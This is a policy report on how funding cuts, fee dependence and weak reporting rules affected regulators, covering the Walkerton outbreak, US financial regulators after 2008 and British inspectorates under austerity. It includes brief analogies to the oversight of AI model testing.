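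Between 8 and 12 May, 134 millimetres of rain fell on Walkerton. The rain washed bacteria from manure on a nearby farm into Well 5, a shallow well in fractured rock. The farmer had followed accepted practice. The bacteria included *E. coli* O157:H7, which can cause kidney failure. The utility routinely added less chlorine than the province required, and the bacteria overwhelmed it.

Measuring the chlorine left in the water daily would almost certainly have revealed the problem. Frank Koebel, the utility's foreman, checked the well on 13 and 14 May but did not measure the chlorine. For more than 20 years the utility's staff had skipped this measurement on most days and entered made-up figures in the log.

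On 15 May the utility took samples and sent them to A&L, which tested them accurately. The results showed gross contamination, and on 17 May A&L telephoned and faxed them to Stan Koebel, the utility's general manager and Frank's brother. A&L did not tell the environment ministry or the health unit.

Two children went into hospital with bloody diarrhoea on 18 May. The next day the health unit asked Stan Koebel whether anything was wrong with the water, and he said he thought it was "okay". He was hiding that another well had run without chlorination for several days. The health unit first suspected food, the usual source of this infection. On 20 May a utility employee anonymously told the ministry's emergency line about some of the failed tests, but when ministry staff called Koebel, he misled them too.

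The health unit advised residents to boil their water at 1.30 p.m. on 21 May, after a hospital laboratory confirmed the *E. coli* infection. The unit did not learn of A&L's results until 23 May, six days after A&L had sent them to the utility. The first patient had died on 22 May. Twenty-seven people developed a serious complication that can cause kidney failure.

### What caused the outbreak and what made it worse

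The province appointed a judge, Dennis O'Connor, to investigate. He heard 114 witnesses, including the premier, over nine months. His *Report of the Walkerton Inquiry* (2002) distinguished between measures that would have prevented the outbreak and measures that would only have made it smaller.

| Missing safeguard | Likely effect | Connection with the budget cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous chlorine and turbidity (cloudiness) monitors at Well 5 | Would have prevented the outbreak | Indirect: the cuts made it less likely that the ministry would see the need for them |
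| Daily chlorine measurements by the operators | Would very probably have made the outbreak much smaller | Indirect: the cuts made it less likely that the ministry would discover the bad practice |
| A binding duty on laboratories to report bad results | Boil-water advice by 19 May; 300 to 400 fewer illnesses, but probably no fewer deaths | Direct: the government privatised testing to save money and did not add the duty |

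If Stan Koebel had answered honestly on 19 May, he would have prevented about as many illnesses as the reporting duty would have. But O'Connor rejected the government's argument that Koebel or the utility was solely to blame. The operators lacked the training to recognise that Well 5 needed monitors, and it was the ministry's job to require the monitors.

Most of the ministry's failures began before the 1996 cuts. It approved Well 5 in 1979 without operating conditions, although officials knew that surface water could contaminate it. In 1994 the province's guideline began to call for continuous monitoring at such wells, but the ministry did not review its earlier approvals. Inspectors visited in 1991, 1995 and 1998 and missed both the well's vulnerability and the false records. A bigger budget would not have helped much if inspectors were still not told to examine the well's history or daily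 logs.

The strongest case against the cuts concerns the lack of follow-up to the 1998 inspection. The inspector had found *E. coli* in treated water and too little chlorine, and O'Connor thought that a proper follow-up should have exposed the utility's practices. More than two years later, the ministry had not scheduled another visit. O'Connor found no direct evidence that the cuts were the reason and was not certain that a better-funded ministry would have gone back. He concluded only that the cuts made a return visit less likely, which is consistent with the fact that the time Owen Sound's staff spent on water had halved.

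Ministers knew the cuts carried risks. The environment ministry's business plan, which the Cabinet approved on 28 February 1996, warned that fewer inspections and weaker enforcement might endanger health and the environment. Harris testified that he had considered the risks manageable but could not identify any document that had persuaded him of this. No one had assessed how large the risks were or how to manage them. In May, the ministry published a version of the plan that left out the warnings and promised reform "without lowering the current high level of environmental protection".

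O'Connor criticised the speed of the change and the failure to regulate the laboratories, but he did not judge whether private testing was a good policy. Some outside critics also put most of the blame on poor regulation. The Energy Probe Research Foundation's *Written Submissions Regarding Part I of the Walkerton Inquiry* (2001) called the province's oversight of water systems "grossly inadequate" and argued that the government had failed to follow its own stated policies.

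### The repair

In August 2000, three months after the outbreak, Ontario began requiring laboratories that found unsafe water to tell the environment ministry, the Medical Officer of Health and the operator. The same regulation required laboratory accreditation and regular public reports on water quality. The ministry inspected all 659 water plants in 2000–01, up from 185 the year before, and set a goal of annual inspections. The legislature then passed the *Safe Drinking Water Act, 2002*, which covers both water systems and testing.

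The reforms cost far more than a reporting rule alone would have. Fortin and Loudon (2002), in *The Cost of Clean Water*, estimated that two new water regulations would cost between $100 million and $520 million to introduce and between $41 million and $200 million a year after that. The inquiry's recommendations would add $99 million to $280 million at the start and $17 million to $49 million a year. The combined running costs equal between 4 and 18 per cent of what Ontario's municipalities spent on water systems in 1999. The ranges are wide because the estimates, which cover equipment and training as well as oversight, rest on many assumptions.

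Paying for the changes was politically harder than passing the rules. In 2002 the province passed a law to make towns recover the full cost of water from users, but the law firm Siskinds later reported no progress. O'Connor recommended that the government assess the risks before cutting any water safety programme. A public service union wanted the ministry's budget restored to an earlier level, but he declined to recommend this because that figure would be as arbitrary as some of the cuts.

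O'Connor advised keeping inspections inside the ministry so that ministers would answer directly for failures. He was willing to leave routine testing to private laboratories under strict conditions. In the Walkerton Inquiry's *The Role of Laboratories*, he recommended that the ministry license them, inspect them when necessary and publish the results of their accreditation audits. He also said that commercial confidentiality should not restrict what the laboratories disclosed about drinking water. He wanted the ministry to keep its own laboratory because inspectors need to understand the work they inspect. According to Ohman (2025), Ontario is still the only province that requires separate audits of drinking-water laboratories under provincial licences.

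A private company that tests AI models for developers could end up in A&L's position. It might correctly find that a model gives dangerous help with a cyberattack, then tell only the developer because its contract requires confidentiality. A government could move the test to a public body, or it could require the company by law to report such results to a named authority within a fixed time, whatever its contract says. This rule would be harder to write than Ontario's, because the province's limit for *E. coli* in drinking water was zero, while few AI tests have a result that everyone agrees is unsafe. The authority would also need staff who could understand the report, and it would need the power to act on it, as Walkerton's health officer could have done on 17 May.

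## Financial regulators after 2008: paid by Congress or by industry

The 2008 financial crisis set off a deep recession, but oversight of American finance at first grew. Congress raised the budgets of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees share and bond markets, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees derivatives. Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as the price of oil or an interest rate. In 2010 Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which gave both agencies large new duties. The CFTC's rapid growth ended within about three years, before most of its new work had begun.

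### The rise in funding

Both agencies had been shrinking before the crash. The SEC's staff fell by a tenth between 2005 and 2007, from 3,851 to 3,465, according to its *Frequently Requested FOIA Document*. The CFTC had 437 staff in 2007, which it called a historic low. The table draws on the SEC's *Budget History* and the CFTC's *Summary of OMB and Congressional Action on Appropriations*, and on later testimony and budget reports for the 2013 and 2014 figures. The 2013 budgets are shown after sequestration.

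| Fiscal year | SEC budget ($ million) | President's request for the CFTC ($ million) | CFTC budget ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 882 | 127 | 98 |
| 2008 | 906 | 116 | 111 |
| 2009 | 953 | 130 | 146 |
| 2010 | 1,111 | 161 | 169 |
| 2011 | 1,185 | 261 | 202 |
| 2012 | 1,321 | 308 | 205 |
| 2013 | 1,255 | 308 | 195 |
| 2014 | 1,350 | 315 | 215 |

Over these seven years the SEC's budget grew by 53 per cent and the CFTC's by 119 per cent, while consumer prices rose by about 14 per cent. In 2009 and 2010 Congress gave the CFTC more than the president had asked for, but by 2012 it was giving two-thirds of the request.

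In December 2010 the House of Representatives voted to raise the SEC's budget to $1.25 billion and the CFTC's to $261 million while freezing most other agencies' budgets, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC takes one step closer to $1.25B budget* (2010). Republicans, who had opposed much of Dodd-Frank, took control of the House in January 2011. The final budgets were lower, at $1.185 billion for the SEC and $202 million for the CFTC.

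The SEC estimated that it would need an extra $109 million for its Dodd-Frank work in 2012, and the CFTC estimated an extra $77 million, according to MarketWatch. MarketWatch expected neither agency to receive more than the year before. The CFTC received $3 million more, but the SEC's budget rose by $136 million.

Part of the reason may be that fees on share trades offset the SEC's appropriation. The SEC's *FY 2025 Congressional Budget Justification* describes the agency's funding as "deficit neutral", so holding it down does little for the public finances. The CFTC has no such fees. The White House repeatedly proposed charging derivatives traders to pay for it, but Compliance Week noted that the idea never overcame opposition in Congress. The fees are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the SEC was also much better known and had missed Bernard Madoff's huge investment fraud.

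### New duties without new staff

Dodd-Frank required the SEC to write 95 sets of rules and the CFTC to write 60. It also put the CFTC in charge of most of the market in swaps, private contracts in which two parties exchange payments, such as interest at a fixed rate for interest at a variable one. Poorly understood swaps had spread losses through the financial system in 2008. The law required dealers to register, hold capital, report their trades and send standard swaps through clearing houses, which stand between buyer and seller and cover the loss if one of them defaults.

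The CFTC's *President's Budget FY 2016* (2015) put the American swaps market at more than $400 trillion. This figure exaggerates the agency's workload because it counts the sums on which payments are calculated, and the money at risk is far smaller. The number of firms and people registered with the CFTC is a better guide. In *Testimony of Mark P. Wetjen* (2014), the agency's acting chairman told a Senate subcommittee that this number had risen by at least 40 per cent in four years.

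The CFTC calculated that it needed 398 more staff to carry out the Dodd-Frank Act, but its workforce fell from 682 in 2010, when Congress passed the law, to 648 in May 2014. In 2010 it had spent $13 million, 8 per cent of its resources, on office space for a workforce that it expected to more than double within four years.

The shortage was most visible in examinations. According to Wetjen, 38 people had to examine 102 swap dealers and nearly 100 brokers, which held $218 billion of customers' money. The agency had fewer examiners than in 2010 for almost twice as many firms, and they could carry out only limited reviews. The enforcement staff had fallen to 147, fewer than the roughly 154 it had in 2002, when the agency had no responsibility for swaps. The CFTC's *Overview of the FY 2014 Budget & Performance Plan* lists 166 at the end of 2012, so most of the recent loss had happened in less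 than two years.

Wetjen was asking for another $65 million, so he had a strong incentive to stress the gaps. But the staff numbers are easy to check, and they are consistent with the agency's record in 2013, when it missed its own targets for examining brokers and for checking the security of firms' computer systems. He also reported that broker failures had cost customers more than $1 billion, temporarily or permanently, but he did not show that more examiners would have prevented those losses.

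By then the CFTC had completed about 50 rules. Dodd-Frank set deadlines for writing most of them, but few for checking that firms complied. It did require the agency to examine the most important clearing houses every year. Because money was short, the agency largely put work with legal deadlines first, so it gave those examinations priority and visited other clearing houses less often.

The SEC grew to more than 4,000 staff by 2014, but it too was far behind on examinations. Compliance Week reported that the agency examined 8 per cent of the country's 11,000 registered investment advisers in 2012. At that rate, it would examine the average adviser about once every 12 years.

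### Bank supervisors on their own income

Three federal bank supervisors did not depend on Congress for their budgets. The OCC charges fees to the national banks it oversees. The FDIC draws on an insurance fund that banks pay into. The Federal Reserve earns interest on the bonds it holds, sets its own budget and passes the surplus to the Treasury.

The Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, argued in *The Omnibus Spending Bill Highlights Contrasts in the Autonomy of Financial Regulators* that bank supervisors had avoided the problems of the SEC and the CFTC because they did not depend on Congress for funding. Between 2010 and 2013, funding grew by 14 per cent at the SEC and 16 per cent at the CFTC, while operating expenses grew by about 30 per cent at the Federal Reserve and almost 50 per cent at the OCC.

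Of the three regulators whose budgets Congress did not control, only the Federal Reserve clearly grew faster than those whose budgets it did. About seven-tenths of the OCC's growth came from taking over the supervision of thrifts in 2011. Without that, its budget grew by roughly 15 per cent, the same as the budgets Congress controlled. The FDIC chose a moderate increase of 11 per cent between 2010 and 2012. The more important difference is that the OCC collected fees from the thrifts it took over, while the CFTC collected nothing from the swap dealers it took on.

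### Sequestration and shutdowns

Independent income made a much clearer difference in 2013. Sequestration took $66 million from the SEC, 5 per cent of its budget, even though the SEC's fees covered its costs. It took about the same proportion from the CFTC, which put its entire staff on unpaid leave for two days. At a hearing in March 2014, a House member complained that the CFTC had legal authority to spend enough to avoid the leave. The agency had used that authority in January 2014 to prevent further unpaid leave. The bank supervisors escaped the cuts. The Federal Reserve's spending lies outside the federal budget, and the law behind sequestration exempted the OCC's fees and the FDIC's insurance fund by name.

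The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had no such exemption. Drug and device companies pay it fees, and in return it commits to review deadlines. According to the Center for Effective Government, the fees nearly double its budget. In 2013 sequestration also applied to the fees, so the FDA kept collecting them but could not spend roughly $80 million that companies had already paid for reviews. The money could not go to other programmes either, so withholding it slowed the FDA's work without funding anything else. After protests from companies and patient groups, Congress released the money in a spending law in January 2014, ten months after sequestration began.

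An industry levy therefore protects a regulator from budget cuts only if the law lets the regulator spend the money without further permission. The SEC and FDA both collected fees from industry, but those fees passed through the appropriations process and were cut like tax money.

Shutdowns also disrupted the regulators funded by Congress but not those funded by industry, with one exception. When appropriations lapsed for 16 days in October 2013, the CFTC kept only 28 of its roughly 680 employees at work, but the SEC stayed open by spending money left over from earlier years. The SEC could not do this in the 43-day shutdown of October and November 2025, when both agencies sent home more than 90% of their staff and the SEC stopped reviewing most new share offerings. The bank supervisors worked through both shutdowns.

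### The Office of Thrift Supervision

Fees can also make a regulator reluctant to upset the firms that pay them. The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), which Congress created in 1989 after the savings and loan collapse, funded itself through assessments that rose with the size of each thrift. By the mid-2000s it relied heavily on a few large mortgage lenders. Washington Mutual, the biggest, paid between 12 and 15 per cent of the agency's income.

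A bank could also switch to a different federal supervisor by changing its charter, and its fees went with it. Thrifts had deprived California's state regulator of much of its fee income in a similar way in the early 1980s. In March 2007 Countrywide, the country's largest mortgage lender, gave up its national bank charter and became a thrift, which moved a large source of fees from the OCC to the OTS.

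Within 18 months, most of the institutions that paid the largest fees to the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) had failed or found a buyer. Bank of America agreed to buy Countrywide in January 2008. IndyMac failed in July. Washington Mutual, with about $307 billion in assets, failed in September and remains the largest bank failure in American history.

The inspectors general of the Treasury and the FDIC jointly reported in 2010 that Washington Mutual had failed mainly because of its high-risk lending, and that OTS examiners had repeatedly found the bank's weaknesses without making managers correct them. The next year a Senate subcommittee counted more than 500 serious deficiencies that examiners had recorded at the bank between 2004 and 2008. It concluded that the OTS had failed to force improvements and had treated the firms it supervised as constituents. Unlike the supervisors in Dallas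 in 1983, the OTS had enough examiners to discover what was wrong, but its leaders did not act on the findings.

These findings fit the theory that the fees bought leniency but do not prove it. The OTS's leaders also believed in light regulation, as did many officials who had no fees to lose. The official inquiry into the crisis criticised the Federal Reserve, whose income did not depend on the lenders it oversaw, for failing to set sound mortgage standards. Fee dependence probably made the OTS more permissive than its leaders' beliefs alone would have. Dodd-Frank abolished the OTS, and the OCC took over most of its work in July 2011. This left lenders with one fewer supervisor to choose from, but the OCC still depended on fees from large banks.

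A levy on AI developers could create the same dependence, because a few companies would pay most of it. Those companies could threaten to release their models in other countries first, although they could not switch to another federal supervisor unless Congress created one.

### When officials refuse the money

Dodd-Frank created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) to protect borrowers and savers, and gave it some of the best-protected funding of any American regulator. The CFPB's director asks the Federal Reserve for the money the bureau needs, up to a legal cap, and Congress does not vote on it each year. The Supreme Court upheld the arrangement in 2024.

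The Trump administration began shrinking the bureau in February 2025. Russell Vought, the acting director, also ran the White House budget office. In July Congress nearly halved the most the bureau could ask for, from 12 per cent of the Federal Reserve's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted for wages, to 6.5 per cent, according to GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026).

In November the Justice Department went further, arguing that the Federal Reserve had nothing to transfer to the CFPB. The law lets the CFPB draw on the Federal Reserve's "combined earnings". T. Elliot Gaiser, who headed the department's Office of Legal Counsel, argued that "earnings" meant profits, and since 2022 the Federal Reserve had paid out more in interest than it took in. Judge Amy Berman Jackson rejected this argument on 30 December, Banking Dive reported, and pointed out that the transfers had continued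 without trouble during the loss-making years.

Vought then requested $145 million for the next quarter rather than risk being held in contempt (American Banker, *Vought capitulates to court order, asks for CFPB funding*). In March 2026 a court in California permanently barred the bureau from relying on the Justice Department's theory (Goodwin, 2026, *Court Rejects DOJ Office of Legal Counsel Funding Theory*). A third judge ruled in September that the attempt to halt the funding was unlawful and unconstitutional (Berry, 2026, *Another judge rejects Trump's attempt to halt CFPB funding*).

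The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau still received funding, but it had stopped much of its oversight. A second GAO report, also called *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* and published on 1 December 2026, found that the bureau had closed 83 per cent of its ongoing examinations and dropped 57 per cent of its enforcement cases. It had opened one new case under its new priorities, compared with between 8 and 56 in earlier years. Nearly 40 per cent of its staff, 679 people, retired or left voluntarily between January 2025 and July 2026.

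By those figures, about 1,040 people remained. The bureau's latest plan would leave about 570, a cut of 67 per cent from the starting level. In June an appeals court declined to approve the layoffs immediately and sent the plan to a district judge, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Sends CFPB Layoff Fight Back To District Court*.

The bureau defends the cuts as a change of policy. Its chief legal officer, Mark Paoletta, told the GAO that the bureau had targeted companies it disliked without evidence of harm to consumers, and that Congress had endorsed a smaller agency by reducing its funding. Neither side describes the cuts as a response to a shortage of tax revenue. In this case independent funding protected the bureau's money, but its leaders still decided how much examining and enforcing it would do.

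A dispute in October 2026 exposed a simpler weakness. The Federal Housing Finance Agency supervises Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which guarantee a large share of American mortgages. It charges them assessments and passes part of the money to its inspector general, whose office investigates mortgage fraud and checks the agency. The office asked for $57.6 million for fiscal year 2027, but the agency's director, Bill Pulte, allowed it $20 million.

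The office warned Congress that it would lose 70 to 80 per cent of its staff and end essentially all its criminal investigations. Eleven Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee (2026) quoted the warning in a letter to Pulte. They called the cut unlawful because the law requires the assessments to cover the office's reasonable costs. Newhouse (2026) reported in *Housing finance agency chief moves to slash watchdog's budget* that Democrats also demanded Pulte's resignation. The office had been involved in an earlier investigation of Pulte, and Kurtz (2026) wrote in *Bill Pulte Guts the IG Office That Investigated Him* that the cut looked like retaliation. The motive is unproven, but a shortage of public money is unlikely to explain the cut, because the mortgage companies were paying. The agency had always passed on the office's money on time until that year, so the arrangement had looked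 safe for 15 years.

### Does it matter who caused the crisis?

One hypothesis from the years after 2008 is that a regulator gains money in a downturn if the public blames the industry it regulates, and otherwise loses it. The House vote of December 2010 fits this well, since the House voted to increase funding for the SEC and CFTC while freezing most other agencies' budgets. The Center for Effective Government tracked four agencies that had nothing to do with the crash, which were responsible for the environment, workplaces, meat, and food and drugs. It found that their budgets had stagnated or fallen over about a decade, after adjusting for inflation. This also fits the hypothesis, but it is weaker evidence because the Center campaigned for larger budgets and part of the stagnation came before 2008.

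The crash in technology shares that began in 2000 offers a better test. Large accounting frauds at the energy trader Enron and the telephone company WorldCom followed. The budget of the SEC, which polices company accounts, rose from $423 million in 2001 to $913 million in 2005, and its staff grew by 31 per cent. Over the same four years, the CFTC's staff shrank by 11 per cent. Both agencies answered to the same president and Congress in the same economy, but most of the blame fell on the industry that the SEC regulated.

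Neither agency's increases lasted. The SEC's budget slipped back to $882 million by 2007, and the CFTC's stalled after 2011. Public anger may have faded, or the change of party in the House may have mattered more after 2010, but two episodes are too few to tell.

The savings and loan crisis complicates the hypothesis, because the thrifts' heavy losses in 1981 and 1982 did not lead to stronger supervision. At the time, most people saw the thrifts as victims of high interest rates. Congress overhauled their supervision in 1989, after reckless lending had become a scandal and taxpayers faced the bill. The losses led to stronger oversight only after voters and politicians blamed the industry for them. Even then, a regulator that shared the blame could be abolished, as the Bank Board was in 1989 and the OTS was in 2011.

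Under the hypothesis, if AI firms led a market crash because they had earned too little and borrowed too much, investors would blame accounts, loans and circular deals. New money would then go to the SEC and the bank supervisors, as it did after the dot-com crash, while AI testing bodies would compete for funds with every other small agency. A government that saw AI developers as victims of a market panic might even relax the rules on them to help them recover.

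The prediction changes if an AI system causes the crisis, for example by helping attackers disable several large banks. Testing and enforcement bodies could then expect new powers and larger budgets even in a deep recession, because the sums are small. The CFTC's annual budget rose by $117 million between 2007 and 2014, and Congress granted most of that increase when the federal deficit was above $1 trillion. If the earlier pattern held, the increases would stop after about three or four years, and some of the new duties might begin only after that.

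## British regulators under austerity after 2010

Britain cut its regulators slowly, and mostly while its economy was growing. The recession ended in 2009, and the main cuts ran from 2011 to the end of the decade. Most of the affected bodies shrank, but the government's forensic laboratories closed.

### From the Treasury to the inspector

The British state borrowed one pound for every four it spent in 2009–10, according to HM Treasury's *Spending Review 2010*. Debt interest cost £43 billion a year, more than the state spent on schools in England. The coalition government that took office in May 2010 set four-year budgets that protected health and overseas aid and cut other departments by an average of 19 per cent after inflation. The Treasury said the outgoing Labour government had planned cuts at the same pace, so regulators would probably have lost money whoever won the election.

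The environment department was to lose 29 per cent of its running budget, and councils 28 per cent of their main grant. Councils also raise a local tax, so the Treasury expected their total spending to fall by only 14 per cent. But the Treasury also lifted restrictions on how councils used their grants, which let them move money from inspection to services such as social care.

A department's total budget was a poor guide to its regulator's funding. The Department for Work and Pensions, which oversees the workplace safety regulator, was due a rise of 2.3 per cent by 2014–15, but the regulator's government grant roughly halved over the decade. AISI's budget could likewise be cut even if its parent department's total rose.

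### How far the 50 per cent figure holds

Unchecked UK, a campaign coalition that wants stronger enforcement, compared ten national bodies in 2009/10 and 2016/17. It found that their funding had fallen by an average of 50 per cent in real terms and their full-time staff by 30 per cent, according to DeSmog's *Environmental Enforcement Agencies Have Been Crippled by Austerity*. Natural England, which advises on wildlife and conservation, lost the most, at 66 per cent. The Environment Agency's prosecutions of businesses fell by 80 per cent.

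The figure covers only these bodies' environmental and social protection work, according to the coalition's briefing, reprinted in TruePublica's *The Austerity Enforcement Gap*. Campaigners had picked these ten bodies, while Britain had 90 regulators in 2017, according to the National Audit Office's *A Short Guide to Regulation* (2017). The coalition later reported a fall of 41 per cent for major regulators between 2009 and 2019, a figure Good Jobs First cites.

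Official data support the general picture for bodies that relied on taxpayer funding. The safety regulator's grant fell by more than the average cut under the coalition, though over a longer period. The National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament, found that council trading standards services had lost over half their staff. The 50 per cent figure therefore fairly describes a group of protective agencies, but not British regulation as a whole.

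### The Health and Safety Executive

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) inspects factories, farms and building sites and investigates serious accidents. Moretta, Tombs and Whyte (2022) compiled a decade of its figures in *The Escalating Crisis of Health and Safety Law Enforcement in Great Britain*, partly through freedom of information requests. They openly criticise light regulation, but the figures come from HSE itself.

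| | 2009–10 | 2019–20 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government grant (£ million) | 239 | 121 | −58% after inflation |
| All staff | 3,702 | 2,371 | −36% |
| Front-line staff, including inspectors | 1,464 | 1,059 | −28% |
| Enforcement notices | 9,727 | 7,075 | −27% |
| Prohibition notices, which stop dangerous work | 3,933 | 1,950 | −50% |
| Offences prosecuted | 885 | 517 | −42% |

The first large fall in inspections resulted from a policy decision. In March 2011 the government announced that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) would make a third fewer proactive inspections, which are those not prompted by an accident or complaint. The number fell from 33,000 to 21,603 in one year, according to the UK Government's *A final progress report on implementation of health and safety reforms* (2015), and then stayed at about 22,000 or slightly more for several years.

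The later decline looks more like the result of a staff shortage. HSE carried out 16,800 proactive inspections in 2022–23, according to the British Safety Council's *HSE inspections up but prosecutions down over past year*. The yearly figure had fallen to just under 15,000 by July 2026, according to *HSE provides enforcement insight in its Annual General Meeting* (2026), by the law firm Gordons.

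*HSE under pressure* (2023) is a report by Prospect, the inspectors' union, which was campaigning for more money but had detailed figures from HSE. The number of inspectors of all kinds fell from 1,187 in 2010 to 974 in 2022, and inflation had cut the real pay of many staff by 20 to 25 per cent. HSE recruited trainees to fill the gaps, and its factory and construction divisions went from nine qualified inspectors per trainee in 2013 to fewer than two in 2022. The 2022 count leaves out about 50 people in policy and building-safety posts, which the 2013 count may include, so the real change was probably somewhat smaller. Even so, a large share of the experienced inspectors were training recruits in time they would once have spent on inspections.

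HSE also stopped investigating many accidents that its own rules required it to investigate. Prospect reported that a record number of investigations had been cancelled for lack of resources, after senior managers told staff to stop any investigation that did not involve a death unless a head of operations approved it. HSE investigated about 4 per cent of reported injuries and dangerous incidents between 2015 and 2020. The share then dropped sharply, partly because of the pandemic.

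HSE's performance targets concealed much of this. In 2021–22 it was so far behind on inspections after nine months that it did almost nothing else for the last three, and it finished with 16,874 against a target of 14,000. Another target, to complete 90 per cent of non-fatal investigations within a year, covered only the investigations that HSE had begun.

Prosecutions kept falling after 2020. HSE completed 361 in 2018–19 and 216 in 2022–23, a drop of 40 per cent, and the number had recovered only to 250 by 2026. HSE's staff had grown again by then, reaching 2,986 in 2024–25 by its own count, but many of the new people worked on chemicals rules taken over from the EU or on the safety of tall buildings.

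### Charging firms that break the law

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) began charging firms in October 2012. Under its Fee for Intervention, a firm pays for an inspector's time only if the inspector finds a serious breach of safety law. The average bill per business was £953 in the first two years. An independent panel concluded in 2014 that the fee had moved costs from taxpayers to lawbreakers, and firms formally disputed only 0.1 per cent of invoices.

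The fee that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) charged businesses for breaches found at inspection raised much less than HSE had hoped. According to Prospect, HSE had suggested that the fee could bring in £40 million a year from its factory-visiting division alone. The whole scheme recovered £8.7 million in 2013–14. By 2019–20, HSE's annual government grant was £118 million lower than a decade earlier. A regulator that loses inspectors also finds fewer breaches and sends fewer bills, so this kind of fee raises less when the regulator needs the money more.

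Prospect's figures give some evidence that charging only firms in breach did not tempt inspectors to look for billable faults. In the years before the pandemic, nearly half or more of accident investigations found a breach that triggered the fee, yet HSE still cancelled investigations. The fee is still in force, and HSE (2026) raised its hourly rates in April.

### Councils with one officer, or none

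Local councils check safety in shops, offices and warehouses, and enforce most food and consumer law. Their cuts were deeper and far less even than HSE's.

Trading standards services, which deal with unsafe goods, false descriptions and rogue traders, lost 56 per cent of their full-time staff between 2009 and 2016, according to National Audit Office findings reported in *Consumer protection bodies 'underfunded', auditors say* (Eichler, 2016). Twenty services in England had lost more than 60 per cent of their funding since 2011, and some had one qualified officer left to enforce 263 pieces of legislation. A survey by the officers' professional institute put the fall in spending across Britain at 42 per cent, from £213 million to £124 million, according to the Morning Star's *Funding cuts wreck trading standards enforcement*.

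Managers protected food hygiene work more than food standards work. Between 2012–13 and 2017–18, the number of food hygiene staff fell by about 13 per cent relative to the number of food businesses, while food standards staff fell by an estimated 45 per cent, according to National Audit Office figures in Food Safety News' *Budget and staff cuts impacting enforcement in UK* (2020). Hygiene staff look for problems such as dirty kitchens, which can make customers ill within days, whereas standards staff check the accuracy of labels, where errors can go unnoticed for years. Unchecked UK found that the number of British laboratories testing food had fallen from 17 to nine.

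Workplace safety has the fullest record of checks. Councils made 196,200 safety visits in 2009–10 and 39,200 in 2019–20, a fall of 80 per cent, according to Moretta and colleagues. The number of council safety inspectors fell by 57 per cent, from 1,050 to 454. Of the 353 councils that sent in figures, 35 had no safety inspector and 129 had less than one full-time post. A warehouse worker's chance of seeing an inspector therefore depended heavily on the local council.

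Staff losses explain only part of the fall in visits. If each remaining inspector had made as many visits as before, the total would have fallen by 57 per cent. The rest of the fall came from inspectors making fewer visits each, partly because of government policy. In 2011 ministers asked councils to cut safety inspections by at least a third, or 65,000 a year, according to Local Government Lawyer's *DWP plans to cut local authority health and safety inspections*. Councils cut far more than that, perhaps because the request gave them an acceptable reason to save money.

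### Was inspection better targeted?

Ministers argued that inspectors had wasted time on safe, well-run businesses, and that fewer visits to better-chosen sites would protect workers just as well. In the 2015 progress report, Lord Freud, the welfare reform minister, wrote that the changes had not reduced protection. According to the report, councils made 6,300 proactive visits in 2013–14, 95 per cent fewer than in 2009–10. The report presented this as a success because most of the lost visits were to lower-risk premises.

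HSE's field inspections fell by 38 per cent between 2010 and 2018–19, according to Tombs's *Covid at Work*. Enforcement notices fell by only 27 per cent over roughly the same years, so inspectors were apparently finding somewhat more faults per visit. The comparison is rough, because notices also follow accidents and their number varies between about 7,000 and 11,000 a year.

Other figures are hard to reconcile with better targeting. Prohibition notices deal with the most serious dangers, which inspectors should find more often if their visits are better targeted, yet the number of notices halved. SHP's *Government wields axe over safety inspections* (2011) reported that the 2011 policy also ended proactive inspections in agriculture, quarries, and health and social care. The government accepted that these sectors remained comparatively high-risk, but reasoned that inspections were not a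 useful way to reduce the risks there. Agriculture, forestry and fishing still has a death rate 21 times the average for all industries.

The government had also said it did not plan to reduce oversight of chemical plants and offshore oil. Leaked figures in the campaign magazine Hazards show the number of inspectors for these major hazards fell from 130 in 2008 to 95 in 2023. Targeting can explain fewer visits to offices, but not this fall in the number of major-hazard inspectors.

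Workplace deaths did not rise after 2010, but their decline has slowed. HSE's *Work-related fatal injuries in Great Britain, 2026* (2026) counts 126 workers killed in accidents in 2025–26, the lowest total on record outside the pandemic years, compared with 217 twenty years earlier. HSE's *Work-related fatal injuries in Great Britain, 2025* (2025) described the death rate as broadly flat for about a decade. After new modelling, the 2026 edition instead described the rate as still falling, but more slowly than before.

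These numbers rule out a large, immediate rise in fatal accidents, but they can't show what would have happened with more inspectors. Jobs have moved from factories to offices, which lowers deaths under any regulatory system. The count also excludes disease. About 13,000 people a year die from lung disease and cancer caused by exposure at work, often decades earlier, so most effects of missed dust and asbestos inspections in the 2010s would not have appeared yet.

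Moretta and colleagues cite an analysis in which 53 per cent of 258 deaths after the 2011 change happened in sectors classed as low-risk. This is weaker evidence against that classification than it appears, because a sector with many workers can have many deaths even if the risk to each worker is fairly low.

On balance, the cut of 2011–12 was partly a real attempt at targeting, though it left out some dangerous industries. The government's case fits the later record much less well. By 2022 HSE was cancelling accident investigations and officially recording a lack of resources as the reason.

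### The Forensic Science Service

The Forensic Science Service is the closest British example of a government closing a public testing body, although it was not a regulator. It examined blood, fibres, drugs and other evidence for police and courts in England and Wales. From 2005 it was a government-owned company competing with private laboratories, and it still had about 60 per cent of the market.

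In December 2010 ministers announced that they would wind down the Forensic Science Service by March 2012. It was losing about £2 million a month and could run out of money as early as January, according to the UK Government's *Government forensics agency to close*. Police forces, its main customers, had begun to do more forensic work themselves and buy less from the service. They also faced a 20 per cent cut in central funding under the Spending Review.

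Critics disputed the case for closure. In Hansard's *Forensic Science Service Debate* (2012), Andrew Miller, who chaired the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, put the monthly loss closer to £1 million. He also agreed with a colleague that ministers had decided on closure without consulting anyone about its effect on science. Prospect's *MPs join call for review of Forensic Science Service closure* (2011) argued that the official figure ignored savings from a restructuring already under way, and cited a parliamentary estimate that winding up the service had cost £125 million in 2010–11. That sum would have covered losses of £2 million a month for just over five years.

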